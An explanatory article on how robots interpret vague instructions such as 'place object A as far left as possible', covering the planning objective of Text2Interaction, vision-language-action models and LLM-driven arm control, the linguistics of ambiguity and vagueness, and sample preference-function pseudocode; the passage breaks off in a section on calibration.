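# Vague instructions to robots and the gap between the goal a robot infers and the goal the user meant

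## How a robot turns a sentence into a plan

Language-conditioned robot manipulation is the study of how software can turn sentences into robot movements. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) reports that its planning system struggled mainly with vaguely worded preferences, such as "Place object A as far left of the table as possible." The paper attributes this to the many ways of interpreting such a sentence, which lead to a gap between the system's goal and the goal the experimenters had in mind.

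*Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists older ways to instruct robots without ordinary language, including hand-written control rules, remote operation and designing reward functions, all of which require an expert. Some early work on language translated commands into temporal logic, a formal notation that lets software verify a command but takes time and skill to write. Large language models (LLMs) removed much of that labour because they accept ordinary sentences. Some part of the system must still decide whatever the sentence leaves unspecified, and which part does this varies by design.

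### Primitives, actions and the functions that score them

Text2Interaction builds a plan out of primitives, which are basic robot skills such as pick, place, push and hand over. Before the arm can move, each primitive needs a set of numbers, called the action. Thumm and colleagues describe the action on their project page as how to pick or where to place. For the instruction about object A, the primitives are easy to choose (pick up A, then place A on the table). Nearly everything the user cares about depends on the second primitive's action, which sets the exact spot where A is placed. A state describes the scene at one moment, mainly where each object is and which way it faces.

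Before any user gives an instruction, the system learns from records of past attempts at each primitive. Each record contains the state before the attempt, the action, the state afterwards, and whether the attempt worked. The system uses these records to learn a policy that proposes plausible actions, a transition model that predicts the next state, and a feasibility function, Q. Q estimates the probability that the robot can carry out a given action in a given state. An action that requires reaching beyond the arm's range should get a Q near 0. The records contain no instructions, so Q doesn't measure whether anybody wants the action.

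That information comes from the preference function, F. Like Q, F takes a state and an action and returns a number from 0 to 1, but F's number estimates how likely the action is to satisfy the user's request. The system learns Q once and reuses it, while an LLM writes a new F for each instruction as a short piece of Python code.

To test the LLM's functions, the experimenters wrote their own by hand for every test task. They called these oracle preference functions, F*, and treated them as the correct answer when they scored plans. Each F* is one reading of the instruction, meaning one definite goal that the words allow. The F* for "as far left as possible" is based on what the experimenters took the phrase to mean, and another person giving the same instruction might have written a different function.

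### Three levels of preference

Thumm and colleagues sort what a user may care about into three levels. Task preferences concern what the robot should do and determine the sequence of primitives. Motion preferences concern how it carries out that sequence: which path it takes, where it grips objects and where it puts them down. Control preferences concern how fast, soft or precise the movement is. "As far left as possible" is a motion preference because it changes the action but not the sequence of primitives.

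At the control level, the LLM picks from ready-made settings of a safety controller. One variant guarantees a complete stop before the robot could touch a person, another permits contact at low speed, and a third keeps contact forces low. In the user study, the beginner setting capped joint speed at 0.25 radians per second and the expert setting capped it at 2.0.

Some instructions don't make clear which level of the robot's system they apply to. Thumm and colleagues give the example "Put the vase on the desk carefully!", which the LLM could turn into a preference function that favours a small angle between the base of the vase and the desk. It could equally choose a slow controller with low stiffness, so that the vase touches down softly. These behaviours are different, since a vase can land softly while tilted. The LLM has to choose between such interpretations before it can consider distances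 or directions.

### The planner's objective

Thumm and colleagues count a user as satisfied only when two things hold together: the robot can execute every step, and the plan meets the user's preferences. The ordinary rule for joint probabilities then gives

P(user satisfied) = P(feasible) × P(preferences met, given that the plan is feasible).

The second factor splits in the same way into task, control and motion. In the system's standard mode the LLM has already chosen the primitives and the controller settings, so the planner can no longer influence them. It treats their probabilities as constants above zero, and a constant makes no difference to which actions come out on top. What remains is a search over the actions a₁, a₂ and so on, for a plan of H steps:

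maximise ∏ₜ Fₜ(sₜ, aₜ) · Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ), with t running from 1 to H.

For each step, the planner multiplies the chance that the robot can do it by the chance that the user approves of it, then multiplies the results across steps. Starting from the current scene, it evaluates Q and F for an action, uses the transition model to predict the next state, and evaluates the next action there. It searches for good actions with the cross-entropy method, which draws many candidate sequences, keeps the highest-scoring ones, draws new candidates close to those, and repeats.

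Multiplication fits because the user needs everything to go right, and one step that scores zero brings the whole plan's score to zero. Many earlier systems instead added a reward for success to a reward for pleasing the user. Take two spots for object A, with invented numbers. At the edge of the table, F (how well the spot suits the user) is 1.0, but Q (the chance of success) is only 0.1 because the object will probably fall. Further in, both are 0.5. Adding the scores favors the edge (1.1 against 1.0), where the robot fails nine times in ten, while multiplying them favors the inner spot (0.25 against 0.1).

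Thumm and colleagues make the same point with a robot that hands over a screwdriver. The plan most likely to succeed presents the tool so that the user cannot easily take the handle. A second plan would please the user but will almost certainly fail, because the robot must grip the screwdriver by its tip. A third plan is acceptable to the user and workable. Optimising for success alone selects the first plan. Adding the scores for success and user preference selects the second, and only multiplying them selects the third.

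The derivation assumes that a motion preference at one step does not depend on what happens later. Thumm and colleagues found this reasonable in their experiments but expect it to fail in more complex long tasks. The planner also uses a single predicted next state instead of averaging over all possible ones, a simplification they justify by the low variance of their learned transition models.

When an instruction is vague, the most important assumption is that F is close to the true probability that the user would approve. The product has no factor for the chance that F is based on the wrong reading. If F returns 1 for a spot the user would reject, the planner treats that spot as perfect, and more computation makes it better at finding such spots.

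### Shooting and greedy search

In shooting, one of the planner's two modes, the LLM produces the full sequence of primitives, the controller settings and one preference function per step all at once. The planner then searches for the best actions for the whole sequence. This mode is quick when the LLM's first sequence is workable.

Sometimes no choice of actions gives the sequence a score above zero, perhaps because the LLM left out a step such as clearing an obstacle. The system then falls back on greedy search, which looks only for the best next skill. The LLM proposes several candidate primitives, each with its own preference function and controller settings. The system scores each candidate by multiplying F, Q and a third term based on the probability the LLM assigns to that primitive's name as the next step for this instruction. It adds the highest-scoring candidate to the plan, predicts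 the resulting state, and tries shooting again from there.

Only a score of zero triggers this fallback. It catches plans that the robot cannot execute and plans that F rules out. It normally misses a wrong reading of "far left", because the planner can find a feasible spot that scores well under the wrong F, and the system then executes that plan.

### Text2Motion, the predecessor

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) introduced both modes for an earlier system whose planner chose actions for feasibility alone, by maximising the product of their Q values. This let the planner account for how each step affects later ones. For example, if a robot must pick up a hook and pull a box within reach before picking up the box, where it grips the hook determines whether the pull can work. Earlier language-based planners considered only the next skill and tended to miss such dependencies.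 On a set of tabletop tasks built around these dependencies, Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of cases and the earlier methods in 13%.

Text2Motion uses an LLM to translate the instruction into goal conditions, which are statements that are either true or false of a scene. Planning stops when a predicted state makes one of the acceptable combinations true. Asked to push two of three boxes under a rack, the LLM listed all three possible pairs, any of which would count as success. This works well when an instruction leaves the choice of objects open. It offers little help with "as far left as possible", because a condition such as on(A, table) is equally true at every spot on the table, and the planner would favour whichever spot was easiest to reach. F solves this by giving different spots different scores.

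Learned Q values can be misleadingly high in situations unlike the training data, so in Text2Motion, Lin and colleagues trained several copies of each Q function and rejected any step on which the copies disagreed too much. F has no such safeguard. Thumm and colleagues suggest that a check for unfamiliar requests could help with preference functions too, but leave it to future work.

### Vision-language-action models

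Many current robots have no preference function. Instead, they use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motion. *ForeAct* (2026) describes this as an end-to-end mapping. A VLA learns from large collections of robot demonstrations. *LA4VLA* (2026) explains that each demonstration combines what the cameras saw, the sequence of actions, and a sentence that states the goal.

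Training determines how a VLA interprets an instruction. If the demonstrators who were told "far left" usually stopped a hand's width short of the edge, the robot will tend to stop there too. Nobody can look up the definition of "far left" in the network the way they could in a Python function.

Demonstrations can also teach a robot criteria that nobody put into words. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) discuss LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks whose instructions leave out details such as how far a drawer must open. One competing system used a VLA trained on demonstrations that had all passed LIBERO's automatic check for success. Bagherieh and colleagues argue that this leaked the check into the training data and gave the VLA an interpretation that matched the benchmark but could not have come from the instruction alone.

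### General models that command the arm

In the third type of system, a general-purpose AI model that can also write text and code directs the arm itself. Bagherieh and colleagues distinguish this from two older uses, in which the model chooses which ready-made skill to run next or writes a control program before the robot starts. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes much the same distinction. Text2Interaction combines elements of both older uses, since its LLM selects primitives and writes the scoring code in advance.

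AMP1, a system Bagherieh and colleagues built at Apple, shows how direct command works. In its first turn, the model runs code that fetches the instruction, a list of detected objects and camera views of the scene. It then measures the object it needs and writes a series of waypoints, each giving the gripper's position and orientation, its arrival time, and whether it is open or closed. The model can preview the motion before executing it. Afterwards, it looks at new images and decides what to do next. Putting a banana in a bowl took eight turns.

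*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou et al., 2026) expresses the same loop as a formula in which every command depends on the instruction and on the whole history of observations, commands and results. The model can therefore revise its first interpretation of the instruction. For example, if it sees object A sitting oddly close to the edge, it can reconsider what "as far left as possible" was supposed to mean and move the object again. The model itself decides whether to do this, and its interpretation exists only in its reasoning, where no planner scores it against a written F.

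The success rate of these systems depends heavily on the model, the software around it and the tasks. AMP1, running on Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on real robots, while Zhou and colleagues measured a 40% success rate with GPT-6 Astra on a different set of real tasks. These systems are also slow. AMP1's successful trials averaged 280 seconds, of which the robot spent 211 waiting for the model and its processing.

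Researchers also combine the last two designs. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), a general model can either issue waypoints or hand over to a trained policy, such as a VLA, for up to 300 simulation steps at a time. The general model controls when the policy runs and for how long, but it cannot reword the policy's instruction. If it inferred what the user meant by "far left", it could not pass that interpretation to the VLA and would have to place the object itself.

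## Why "as far left as possible" has many readings

Thumm and colleagues don't list the different interpretations of "Place object A as far left of the table as possible", so this section uses an invented scene to show them. A table is 120 cm wide and 80 cm deep. The robot stands at one long side, and the user sits across from it. Object A, a box 20 cm long and 10 cm wide, starts in the middle of the table. All positions are distances from the edge on the robot's left, so the opposite edge is at 120 cm.

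### Whose left

The robot and the user face each other, so the robot's left is the user's right. The box ends up near 0 cm if the robot uses its own left, and near 120 cm if it uses the user's.

A frame of reference is the viewpoint from which people judge left, right, front and behind. Bryant (1996), in *Spatial Frameworks for Perceived Environments*, and the linguist Stephen Levinson each distinguish three frames. In Levinson's relative frame, left depends on where a viewer is. In his intrinsic frame, it depends on the sides of the object itself, so a car's left side stays the same wherever the speaker stands. His absolute frame uses fixed directions such as north and south. A plain table has no front, so it has no left of its own, although a desk with drawers arguably does.

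Li and Allbeck (2020), in *Imperatives for Virtual Humans*, had to choose a frame of reference for animated characters that follow written commands. When a command places something relative to an object, their software works out directions from the object's front and ignores where the speaker stands. Li and Allbeck believe most people do this when they give navigation instructions and the object has an obvious front. For regions of a room, however, the software uses the character's own position and orientation when it enters, so the same word can be interpreted in two different frames within one system.

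Text2Interaction sets the frame of reference in the prompt, where each task description states which direction counts as left, right, front and behind. If the experimenters followed the same definition when they wrote the oracle preference function F*, the frame can't explain much of the discrepancy they observed. The frame would matter more in a home, where nobody knows in advance which side of the table the user will be on.

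### The left part of the table or the space beside it

"Left of" usually places one object outside another. For the instruction "Place the object left of the blue box", Thumm and colleagues show sample code that gives a score of zero unless the object is to the left of the box's position, and a full score once it is at least 10 cm to the left. By the same rule, "left of the table" would mean the space beside the table, and the object could end up on a neighbouring shelf or on the floor. Most listeners would instead take the phrase to mean the left part of the tabletop. A planner would also rule out the space beside the table if its plan ended with placing the object on the table.

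"Far" can also mean far from the listener. Li and Allbeck's characters can follow the command "Go to the far right corner", where the corner meant depends on where the character entered the room. Someone who understood "far left" this way would put the box in the left corner furthest from the robot. The wording "as far left as possible" makes that reading less likely, because "far" most naturally describes how much to the left the box should go.

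A listener who has settled all this still knows only one of the box's two coordinates, because every spot along the left edge is equally far left. The robot could put the box next to its own base, where the user would have to stretch for it, or 80 cm away at the user's side of the table.

### Which part of the box counts

The left edge, centre and right edge of a box are at different positions. A user making room for a laptop probably cares about the right edge of the box, since the free space starts there. A user lining things up along the side of the table cares about the left edge.

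The choice affects which way the robot should turn the box. Suppose it can set the box down lengthways, with the 20 cm side running left to right, or crossways, with the 10 cm side running that way. The table below gives the better orientation and the leftmost position that the relevant part of the box can reach. Negative numbers are beyond the edge of the tabletop. The last column assumes that the box has evenly spread weight and can overhang until it is about to tip.

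| Part that counts | Whole box must rest on the table | Box may overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Left edge of the box | Either way, 0 cm | Lengthways, −10 cm |
| Centre of the box | Crossways, 5 cm | Either way, 0 cm |
| Right edge of the box | Crossways, 10 cm | Crossways, 5 cm |

When overhang is allowed, two robots can both put the box as far left as possible and still turn it differently. A robot that judges position by the box's left edge turns it lengthways, while one that uses the right edge turns it crossways.

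### What "possible" covers

How far left the box can go depends on limits the user hasn't stated. In each case below, the box stands crossways and its position is measured at its centre.

- **Reach.** If the arm can't place anything closer than 15 cm to the left edge, the answer is 15 cm. It is smaller if the robot may put the box down and then push it.
- **Stability.** The box can go to 5 cm if all of it must rest on the table, or almost to 0 cm if it only has to stay up.
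- **Other objects.** A row of books covers the first 25 cm of the table. The box then goes to 30 cm if the books must stay where they are, and to 5 cm if the robot may move them first.
- **Caution.** Many people would keep a box of glasses away from the edge in case somebody knocks it. A margin of 5 cm puts the centre at 10 cm.

In Text2Interaction, the feasibility function Q can account for reach, and for stability to the extent that unstable placements were labeled as failures in the training records. It has no information about whether the user minds if the books move. It also can't account for an accident an hour later, because each record ends once the robot has completed or failed the primitive.

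Another difficulty is that Q is a probability, so somebody has to decide whether a spot where the robot succeeds one time in ten counts as possible. The planner has no such cut-off and may choose a safer placement that is less far to the left. That is often sensible, but a user who said "as far left as possible" may not have wanted that trade-off.

### Whether slightly short still counts

Under a strict reading, only the leftmost permitted spot satisfies the instruction. A robot arm never places an object with perfect accuracy, so almost every attempt would fail. Most users would probably accept a box a few millimetres short of that spot, and some would accept one 5 cm short.

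Li and Allbeck built this kind of tolerance into their definition of "corner". Their software divides a room into a grid and grades the cells in each corner as strict, proximate or near. In a room 6 units wide and 10 long, a corner covers two cells by three. A character told to stand in the corner tries the strict cells first. If those are blocked, the character tries the proximate cells and then the near ones. A robot could grade the left edge of the table the same way, but the designer would still have to choose the width of each band.

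### Ambiguity, vagueness, uncertainty and underspecification

These open choices differ in kind, and robotics researchers don't agree on what to call them. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite seven studies that call missing information ambiguity and four that call much the same thing uncertainty. They propose fixed definitions. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, as when a user asks for the toy car under the table and the robot can't see whether a car is there. Vagueness concerns concepts without definite boundaries, as in "Clean this table thoroughly." Ambiguity arises when an expression has two or more distinct interpretations, as in "Pick up the apple on the table" when several apples are there. A single command can combine them. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" is ambiguous about which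 table and vague about how close is close enough.

Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and Vagueness* (2011), distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness in a similar way. He describes ambiguity as uncertainty about mappings between levels of representation, for example between a string of words and the meanings it can carry, each of which may be clear. In his account, vagueness is uncertainty about the actual meaning of a particular term. Anyone who hears "far left" knows which meaning the speaker intends but may be unable to say whether it applies to a given spot.

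Sun and colleagues have no category for underspecification, where an instruction leaves something out, but linguists do. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity* calls it indeterminacy and gives the example of "kick", which doesn't specify the left or the right foot, though that doesn't give the word two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity makes the same point with "uncle", which applies to both a mother's brother and a father's brother.

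The missing category affects how Sun and colleagues classify some commands. They call "Deliver this glass to another room" ambiguous because the glass could go to several rooms. By the linguists' standard, the command is underspecified, because "another room" has one meaning and every other room satisfies it. If the command is ambiguous, the user has a particular room in mind and the robot needs to find out which, but if it is underspecified, the user may not care and the robot can go to the nearest one.

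LibreTexts describes a test, taken from the linguist Brendan Gillon, for telling ambiguity from indeterminacy. An ambiguous sentence can be both truly affirmed and truly denied in the same situation, while an indeterminate one can't. If the robot and the user are on opposite sides of the table, one can truly say that the box is on the left and the other can truly say that it isn't, so the choice of viewpoint is an ambiguity. The position along the left edge is indeterminate, since nobody could truly deny that the box is at the left edge just because it is closer to the robot than to the user.

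The robot has to work out whose left the user meant, even if "left" has a single meaning that depends on the viewpoint, much as "here" has a single meaning but refers to a different place for each speaker. There are only a few possible viewpoints, the user almost certainly had one of them in mind, and choosing the wrong one sends the box to the wrong end of the table.

Sources also disagree about how ignorance relates to vagueness. Sun and colleagues recognise an "epistemic vagueness" that comes from the robot's limited knowledge, and they equate it with one type of uncertainty. Gillon rejects this use of the word. In a passage that LibreTexts quotes, he argues that if more knowledge would settle whether a term applies, the speaker was ignorant and the term wasn't vague. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took the same view in a 1902 dictionary entry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia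 of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, and traced vagueness to the speaker's unsettled habits of language. Gillon's and Peirce's usage is more helpful here because it separates problems that a better camera could solve from problems that it couldn't.

With these definitions, the choices in "as far left as possible" sort as follows.

| Open choice | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's left or the user's left | Ambiguity | The user had one of a few viewpoints in mind |
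| The left part of the table or the space beside it | Ambiguity | "Left of the table" has two distinct meanings |
| The part of the box that counts | Underspecification | The user didn't mention it |
| The position along the left edge | Underspecification | Many spots are equally far left |
| Whether the box may overhang or the books may move | Underspecification | The user left out the permissions |
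| Whether to leave a margin at the edge | Underspecification | The user left out the purpose and the risks |
| How large a sensible margin is | Vagueness | No exact width separates careful from careless |
| How far short still counts | Vagueness | The user's tolerance has no sharp limit |
| Where exactly the edge is and how far the arm reaches | Uncertainty | Measurement would settle it |

### A superlative has an exact answer

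Thumm and colleagues describe the instruction as a vaguely communicated preference. In everyday speech that is fair, but most of the rows above are not vague in the linguists' sense. The reason lies in the words "as far … as possible", which work like a superlative. Let S be the set of placements that the robot may choose from, and let ℓ(p) be the distance to the left of placement p, measured in one frame of reference and for one part of the box. The instruction then selects

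{ p in S : ℓ(p) ≥ ℓ(q) for every q in S },

which means every permitted placement that no other permitted placement beats. The set may contain many placements, as it does along the straight edge of the table. Its boundary is still sharp. Anyone who knows S and ℓ can check whether a given spot belongs to it, and two people who agree on S and ℓ can't disagree about the answer except through a mistake in measurement.

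Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, offer a way to distinguish "as far left as possible" from a plain "far left". They analyse gradable adjectives, such as "tall" and "expensive", as functions that assign each thing a degree on a scale. Some scales are closed, with a minimum and a maximum, while others are open at one or both ends. The standard a thing must meet also varies. For "tall" it depends on context, whereas "empty" requires that a container have nothing in it. They note that prepositions can be gradable too. For example, English allows "far to the left of the center", though not "very to the left of the center".

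Distance to the left has no maximum in open space. The limits covered by "possible" set one, and "as far left as possible" requires the box to be at that maximum. The phrase behaves like "empty". People call a theatre empty when two seats are still occupied, but they know what a completely empty theatre would be. Linguists call this kind of loose talk imprecision, and Morzycki treats it separately from vagueness. The user's tolerance for a box that falls slightly short is closest to imprecision, because the target is exact.

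This argument depends on a fixed S, but some of the limits that determine S are vague. If the robot should keep the box a safe distance from the edge, someone has to decide what distance is safe, and there is no exact point at which it becomes safe. The instruction therefore remains partly vague. However, the choices that most affect where the box ends up are whose left to use, whether to move the books, and whether the box may leave the table, and a user could choose between definite options for each.

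### "Far left" and "a bit to the left"

"Put the box far left" is vague in the strict sense. In Kennedy and McNally's analysis, the sentence "The box is far left" is true if

ℓ(box) > θ(C),

where C is a comparison class, meaning the things or situations that the speaker is comparing with, and θ(C) is the standard for that class. In typical cases the standard is a norm or average. Their own example is the cost of the Mars Pathfinder mission. Among space missions it was low, so "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive" comes out false. Among things called Pathfinder, which include compasses, mountain bikes and cars, the same sentence is true. In the same way, a spot 30 cm from the edge might be far left on a banquet table and close to the middle on a small desk.

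LibreTexts lists three marks of vagueness from Kennedy's overview: the truth of a vague sentence depends on context, a vague word has borderline cases, and it gives rise to a little-by-little paradox. "Far left" on the table has all three. What counts as far left depends on the size of the table. On the 120 cm table, a box 10 cm from the left edge is clearly far left and one 60 cm away clearly isn't, but people could reasonably disagree about 35 cm. The paradox arises if the box starts at the left edge and moves right 1 mm at a time. No single millimetre seems able to turn a box that is far left into one that isn't. Yet after enough steps the box reaches the right edge, where it isn't far left, and nobody can identify the step that made the difference.

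The paradox doesn't arise for "as far left as possible", because a box even one millimetre short of the leftmost possible position doesn't meet that description. A user who doesn't mind the gap is tolerating a small error.

"A bit to the left" is vague because it has no exact minimum or maximum distance. Moving the box 1 mm would probably seem like not moving it at all, and moving it 40 cm would be more than a bit. The range also depends on the comparison class, since a bit to the left means something different for a picture frame and for a sofa. Unlike "as far left as possible", the phrase depends on where the box is now.

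Comparatives, like superlatives, have a sharp cutoff. In Kennedy and McNally's analysis, "more … than" requires one degree to exceed another, so "further left than the books" needs no standard from context. It can still leave many positions open, because placements 1 mm and 20 cm past the books both satisfy it. An instruction can therefore be underspecified without being vague.

Software can't leave a boundary vague, so designers replace vague words with numbers. Li and Allbeck set "a few" to 4, "several" to 6 and "many" to 8, and let users edit the values. In one of their examples, a character has to eat a few green bananas above a round table. There are fewer than four, so the system displays a warning, although most people would probably call three bananas a few. Thumm and colleagues' sample code gives "left of the blue box" a score that rises steadily between 0 and 10 cm. This is more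 gradual than Li and Allbeck's cut-off, but someone still had to choose the 10 cm, and no information about boxes could show that it is the right number.

A user can truthfully tell a robot whether it may move the books, but would have to make up an answer if the robot asked how many centimetres count as "far left".

### How people judge spatial words

Psychologists have studied these graded boundaries by asking people how well a spatial word fits a picture. Logan and Sadler (1996) proposed that each preposition has a spatial template. *Grounding Language in Perception* describes such a template as specifying how appropriate the word is at each position in a 7-by-7 grid around a reference object. On this account, a person judges whether one object is above another by mentally aligning the template with a frame of reference and checking the fit at the object's position. The viewer therefore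 has to choose a frame of reference, which determines which way left is, before applying the template for "left".

Hayward and Tarr (1995) used the same kind of grid. According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on cognitive science research, their four experiments placed the reference object in the central cell and the other object in each of the remaining 48 cells in turn. In the first experiment, which used three types of display, participants described the pictures in words, to show how their choice of words changed with position. Studies of this kind consistently find a best arrangement with less suitable ones around it. For "above", the best arrangement is one object directly over the other. All the objects lay in a single plane, which limits how far the results extend to objects on a real table.

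Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding spatial language in perception*, modelled the graded judgements mathematically with the attentional vector-sum model. In the model, an arrow runs from each point of the reference object to the other object. Arrows from points that get more of the viewer's attention count for more, and the arrows add up to one overall direction. The closer this direction is to straight up, the more acceptable "above" should be. They compared the model's predictions with people's judgements in seven experiments and report that it was accurate across a variety of arrangements.

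The model has to combine many arrows because there is no single direction between wide objects. In slides about the model, Kluth distinguishes two simple ways to define one. Proximal orientation is the direction from the nearest point of the reference object, while centre-of-mass orientation is the direction between the two objects' centres. For a lamp above one end of a long shelf, the proximal orientation is straight up, but the centre-of-mass orientation is diagonal. The question of which part counts therefore applies to the table as well as the box.

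All the spots along the left edge of the table are equally far left when measured by their distance from that edge. But from the centre of the table, the middle of the left edge is directly left, while each left corner is about 34 degrees off that line. If people judge "left" partly by direction, as the experiments suggest, many should consider the middle of the edge a better example of "left" than a corner. A programmer who only compares left-right coordinates would miss that preference.

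Robotics researchers later tried to learn such judgements from photographs. In *Learning Object Placements For Relational Instructions by Hallucinating Scene Representations*, Mees, Emek and colleagues (2020) asked how far left an object can go and still count as left of another, and where "left" ends and "in front of" begins. They saw no clear way to write down correct answers, so they trained one network to recognise six relations between objects in photographs (inside, left, right, in front, behind and on top). They then inserted an object's features at different positions in that network's internal representation of a scene and recorded which relation it recognised. They used these results to train a second network to map suitable placements for each relation.

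To test the maps, Mees and colleagues asked three people to mark suitable spots in 105 new scenes with a tool like a spray can. They scored the network by dividing the overlap between its areas and the people's by their combined area, so a perfect match would score 1. The average was 0.63 when they included all but the least suitable spots, and 0.44 when they kept only the most suitable. A simpler method that pasted pictures of objects into the photographs scored 0.44 and 0.30. The network that recognised relations was right 98.7% of the time for "left" and 100% for "right", so recognising that one object is to the left of another was much easier than matching people's ideas of where to put it. Three annotators are too few to show how widely people differ, and smaller areas are harder to match in any case.

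A map of this kind works well for "Put the mug to the left of the box", where a typical spot is a good answer. It works less well for "as far left as possible", because the most typical spot for "left" is comfortably beside the reference object, while this instruction calls for the most extreme spot the user would still permit.

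## How a language model turns wording into a preference function

Text2Interaction uses a preference function that an LLM writes for each instruction, and it has no learned map of typical placements. The prompt, the helper functions, the worked examples or the LLM itself therefore has to determine whatever the user left open.

### What the prompt contains

Thumm and colleagues begin every prompt with the same fixed text. It explains the system's purpose, defines terms such as "primitive" and "preference function", describes how the system represents a scene, and lists the robot's primitives. It also specifies the format of the answer, including the inputs the Python function must accept. A list of helper functions follows, which the LLM can use as building blocks.

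The in-context examples come next and show the LLM what a good answer looks like without retraining. Each one describes a scene, defines the directions (left, right, front, behind, up and down), gives an instruction and shows a complete answer. In their tests, Thumm and colleagues put three examples in each prompt, drawn at random from the other test tasks. The prompt ends with the real instruction, in the same format but without an answer.

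In the experiments, the prompt already contained the sequence of primitives and the controller settings, so the LLM wrote only the preference functions. A poor result for "as far left as possible" must therefore come from the function or the planning that follows, not from a badly chosen primitive.

The definition of directions specifies whose left is meant, which is necessary because programmers don't share a convention. In the sample code for the blue box, left is the positive y direction. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system in which an LLM writes robot programs, and in several of its examples positive y means right. A function copied from one system to the other would send the object to the wrong side.

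The version of GPT-4 that Thumm and colleagues used took 29 seconds on average to answer a query. After that, the search runs without the LLM. The planner calls the finished function for every candidate action and does not use the original words.

### From a measurement to a probability

Some helper functions measure the scene. One returns an object's pose (its position and orientation). Others measure the distance between two poses along chosen axes, the angle between two orientations, or how closely an object points in a given direction. The last of these is useful for handing over a screwdriver.

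These measurements are distances and angles, whereas a preference function must return a number from 0 to 1. Three more helpers make the conversion.

| Helper | Result for a measurement m | Numbers the LLM must supply |
|---|---|---|
| threshold | 1 if m ≥ t, otherwise 0 | t |
| linear | 0 below t₁, 1 from t₂ upwards, and (m − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁) in between | t₁ and t₂ |
| normal | Φ((m − μ) / σ) | μ and σ |

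Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 when m equals μ and becomes steeper as σ gets smaller. Each helper can also be reversed so that smaller measurements score higher.

A threshold suits a sharp condition such as "further left than the books", while a linear function or a normal curve can give a vague word a gradual boundary. The choice also affects planning, because Text2Interaction falls back on greedy search only when a plan scores exactly zero. Threshold and linear functions can return zero, but a normal curve only approaches it, so a plan the user would almost certainly reject can still pass as a solution.

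None of the helpers returns an object's size. A pose locates an object by a single reference point, often its centre, so with these helpers the simplest function measures from that point. To measure from the side of the box, the LLM has to get the box's width from the scene description or guess it.

The last two helpers, AND and OR, combine probabilities:

AND(p₁, p₂) = p₁ · p₂

OR(p₁, p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁ · p₂

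Both formulas assume that the two conditions are independent, meaning that knowing whether one holds doesn't change the chance that the other does. Preferences about a single object often break this assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a spot is far enough left for the user and a 50% chance that it leaves enough room for a laptop. If each condition holds whenever the other does, the chance that both hold is 0.5, but AND returns 0.25. If they never hold together, the chance that at least one holds is 1, but OR returns 0.75.

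### The 10 cm in "left of the blue box"

The sample code that Thumm and colleagues give for "Place the object left of the blue box" looks up the position of the blue box, uses the transition model to predict where the object will be after the placement, and measures how far the object is to the left of the box. With d as that distance, it returns

F = 0 if d ≤ 0, d / 10 cm if d is between 0 and 10 cm, and 1 if d ≥ 10 cm.

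The instruction specifies the two objects and the relation between them. The prompt defines which direction is left, and the transition model predicts the position. Whoever writes the function chooses the 10 cm distance, and in normal operation that is the LLM. A comment in the code calls this distance "preferred", although the user expressed no preference about distance.

Beyond 10 cm from the box, F stays at 1, so a spot 60 cm away scores the same on F as one 10 cm away, and the feasibility function Q alone decides where the object goes. F doubles between 5 cm and 10 cm, so the planner will choose the farther spot even if that cuts the chance of success by up to half. A user who only wanted the object somewhere to the left might consider that a bad trade. If both objects are 10 cm wide and their poses refer to their centres, a placement where they touch already gets the full score.

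### Three functions for "as far left as possible"

The pseudocode below shows three functions that an LLM could plausibly return for the box on the 120 cm table. [!] marks each number or choice that the wording didn't specify. The prompt already defines which direction is left.

```
# gap(part) = distance in metres from the left edge of the table
#             to that part of the box, after the placement

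def cutoff(state, action):
    m = gap(centre)                        # [!] centre of the box
    return threshold(m, 0.15, reverse)     # [!] 15 cm

# [!] sharp limit

def slope(state, action):
    m = gap(left_side)                     # [!] left side of the box
    return linear(m, 0.0, 1.20, reverse)   # [!] full score at the edge

# [!] zero at the far edge

# [!] straight line between

def margin(state, action):
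    m    = gap(right_side)                 # [!] right side of the box
    far  = normal(m, 0.20, 0.05, reverse)  # [!] 20 cm  [!] 5 cm

# [!] S-shaped curve
    safe = threshold(gap(left_side), 0.05) # [!] a safety margin

# [!] 5 cm
    return AND(far, safe)                  # [!] independence
```

With the box standing crossways, so that its centre is 5 cm from either side, the functions return these scores.

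| Centre of the box, from the left edge | cutoff | slope | margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 cm | 1 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 30 cm | 0 | 0.79 | under 0.01 |
| 60 cm | 0 | 0.54 | under 0.01 |

All three functions are reasonable, but they score the spot at the very edge differently. The first treats every position in a 15 cm strip as equally good, so the planner picks whichever is easiest to reach. The third rejects the edge because of a safety margin that the user never mentioned, and its best spot scores only 0.84.

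The second function is closest to the meaning of the superlative. "As far left as possible" compares each placement with every other permitted placement, but a preference function receives only one state and one action at a time. It can only return higher scores further left and leave the planner to find the maximum. The planner, however, maximises F times Q, and on this slope moving the box a centimetre left raises F by less than one percentage point. Suppose the arm succeeds 95% of the time with the box at 30 cm and 70% of the time at 5 cm. The products are 0.75 and 0.70, so the planner chooses 30 cm, which few people would call as far left as possible. A steeper slope would fix this case, but the instruction doesn't determine how steep it should be.

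### Whether F is a true probability

The planner's objective assumes that F is calibrated, meaning that it is close to the true probability that the user would approve. Users should then approve about half of the placements that score 0.5.

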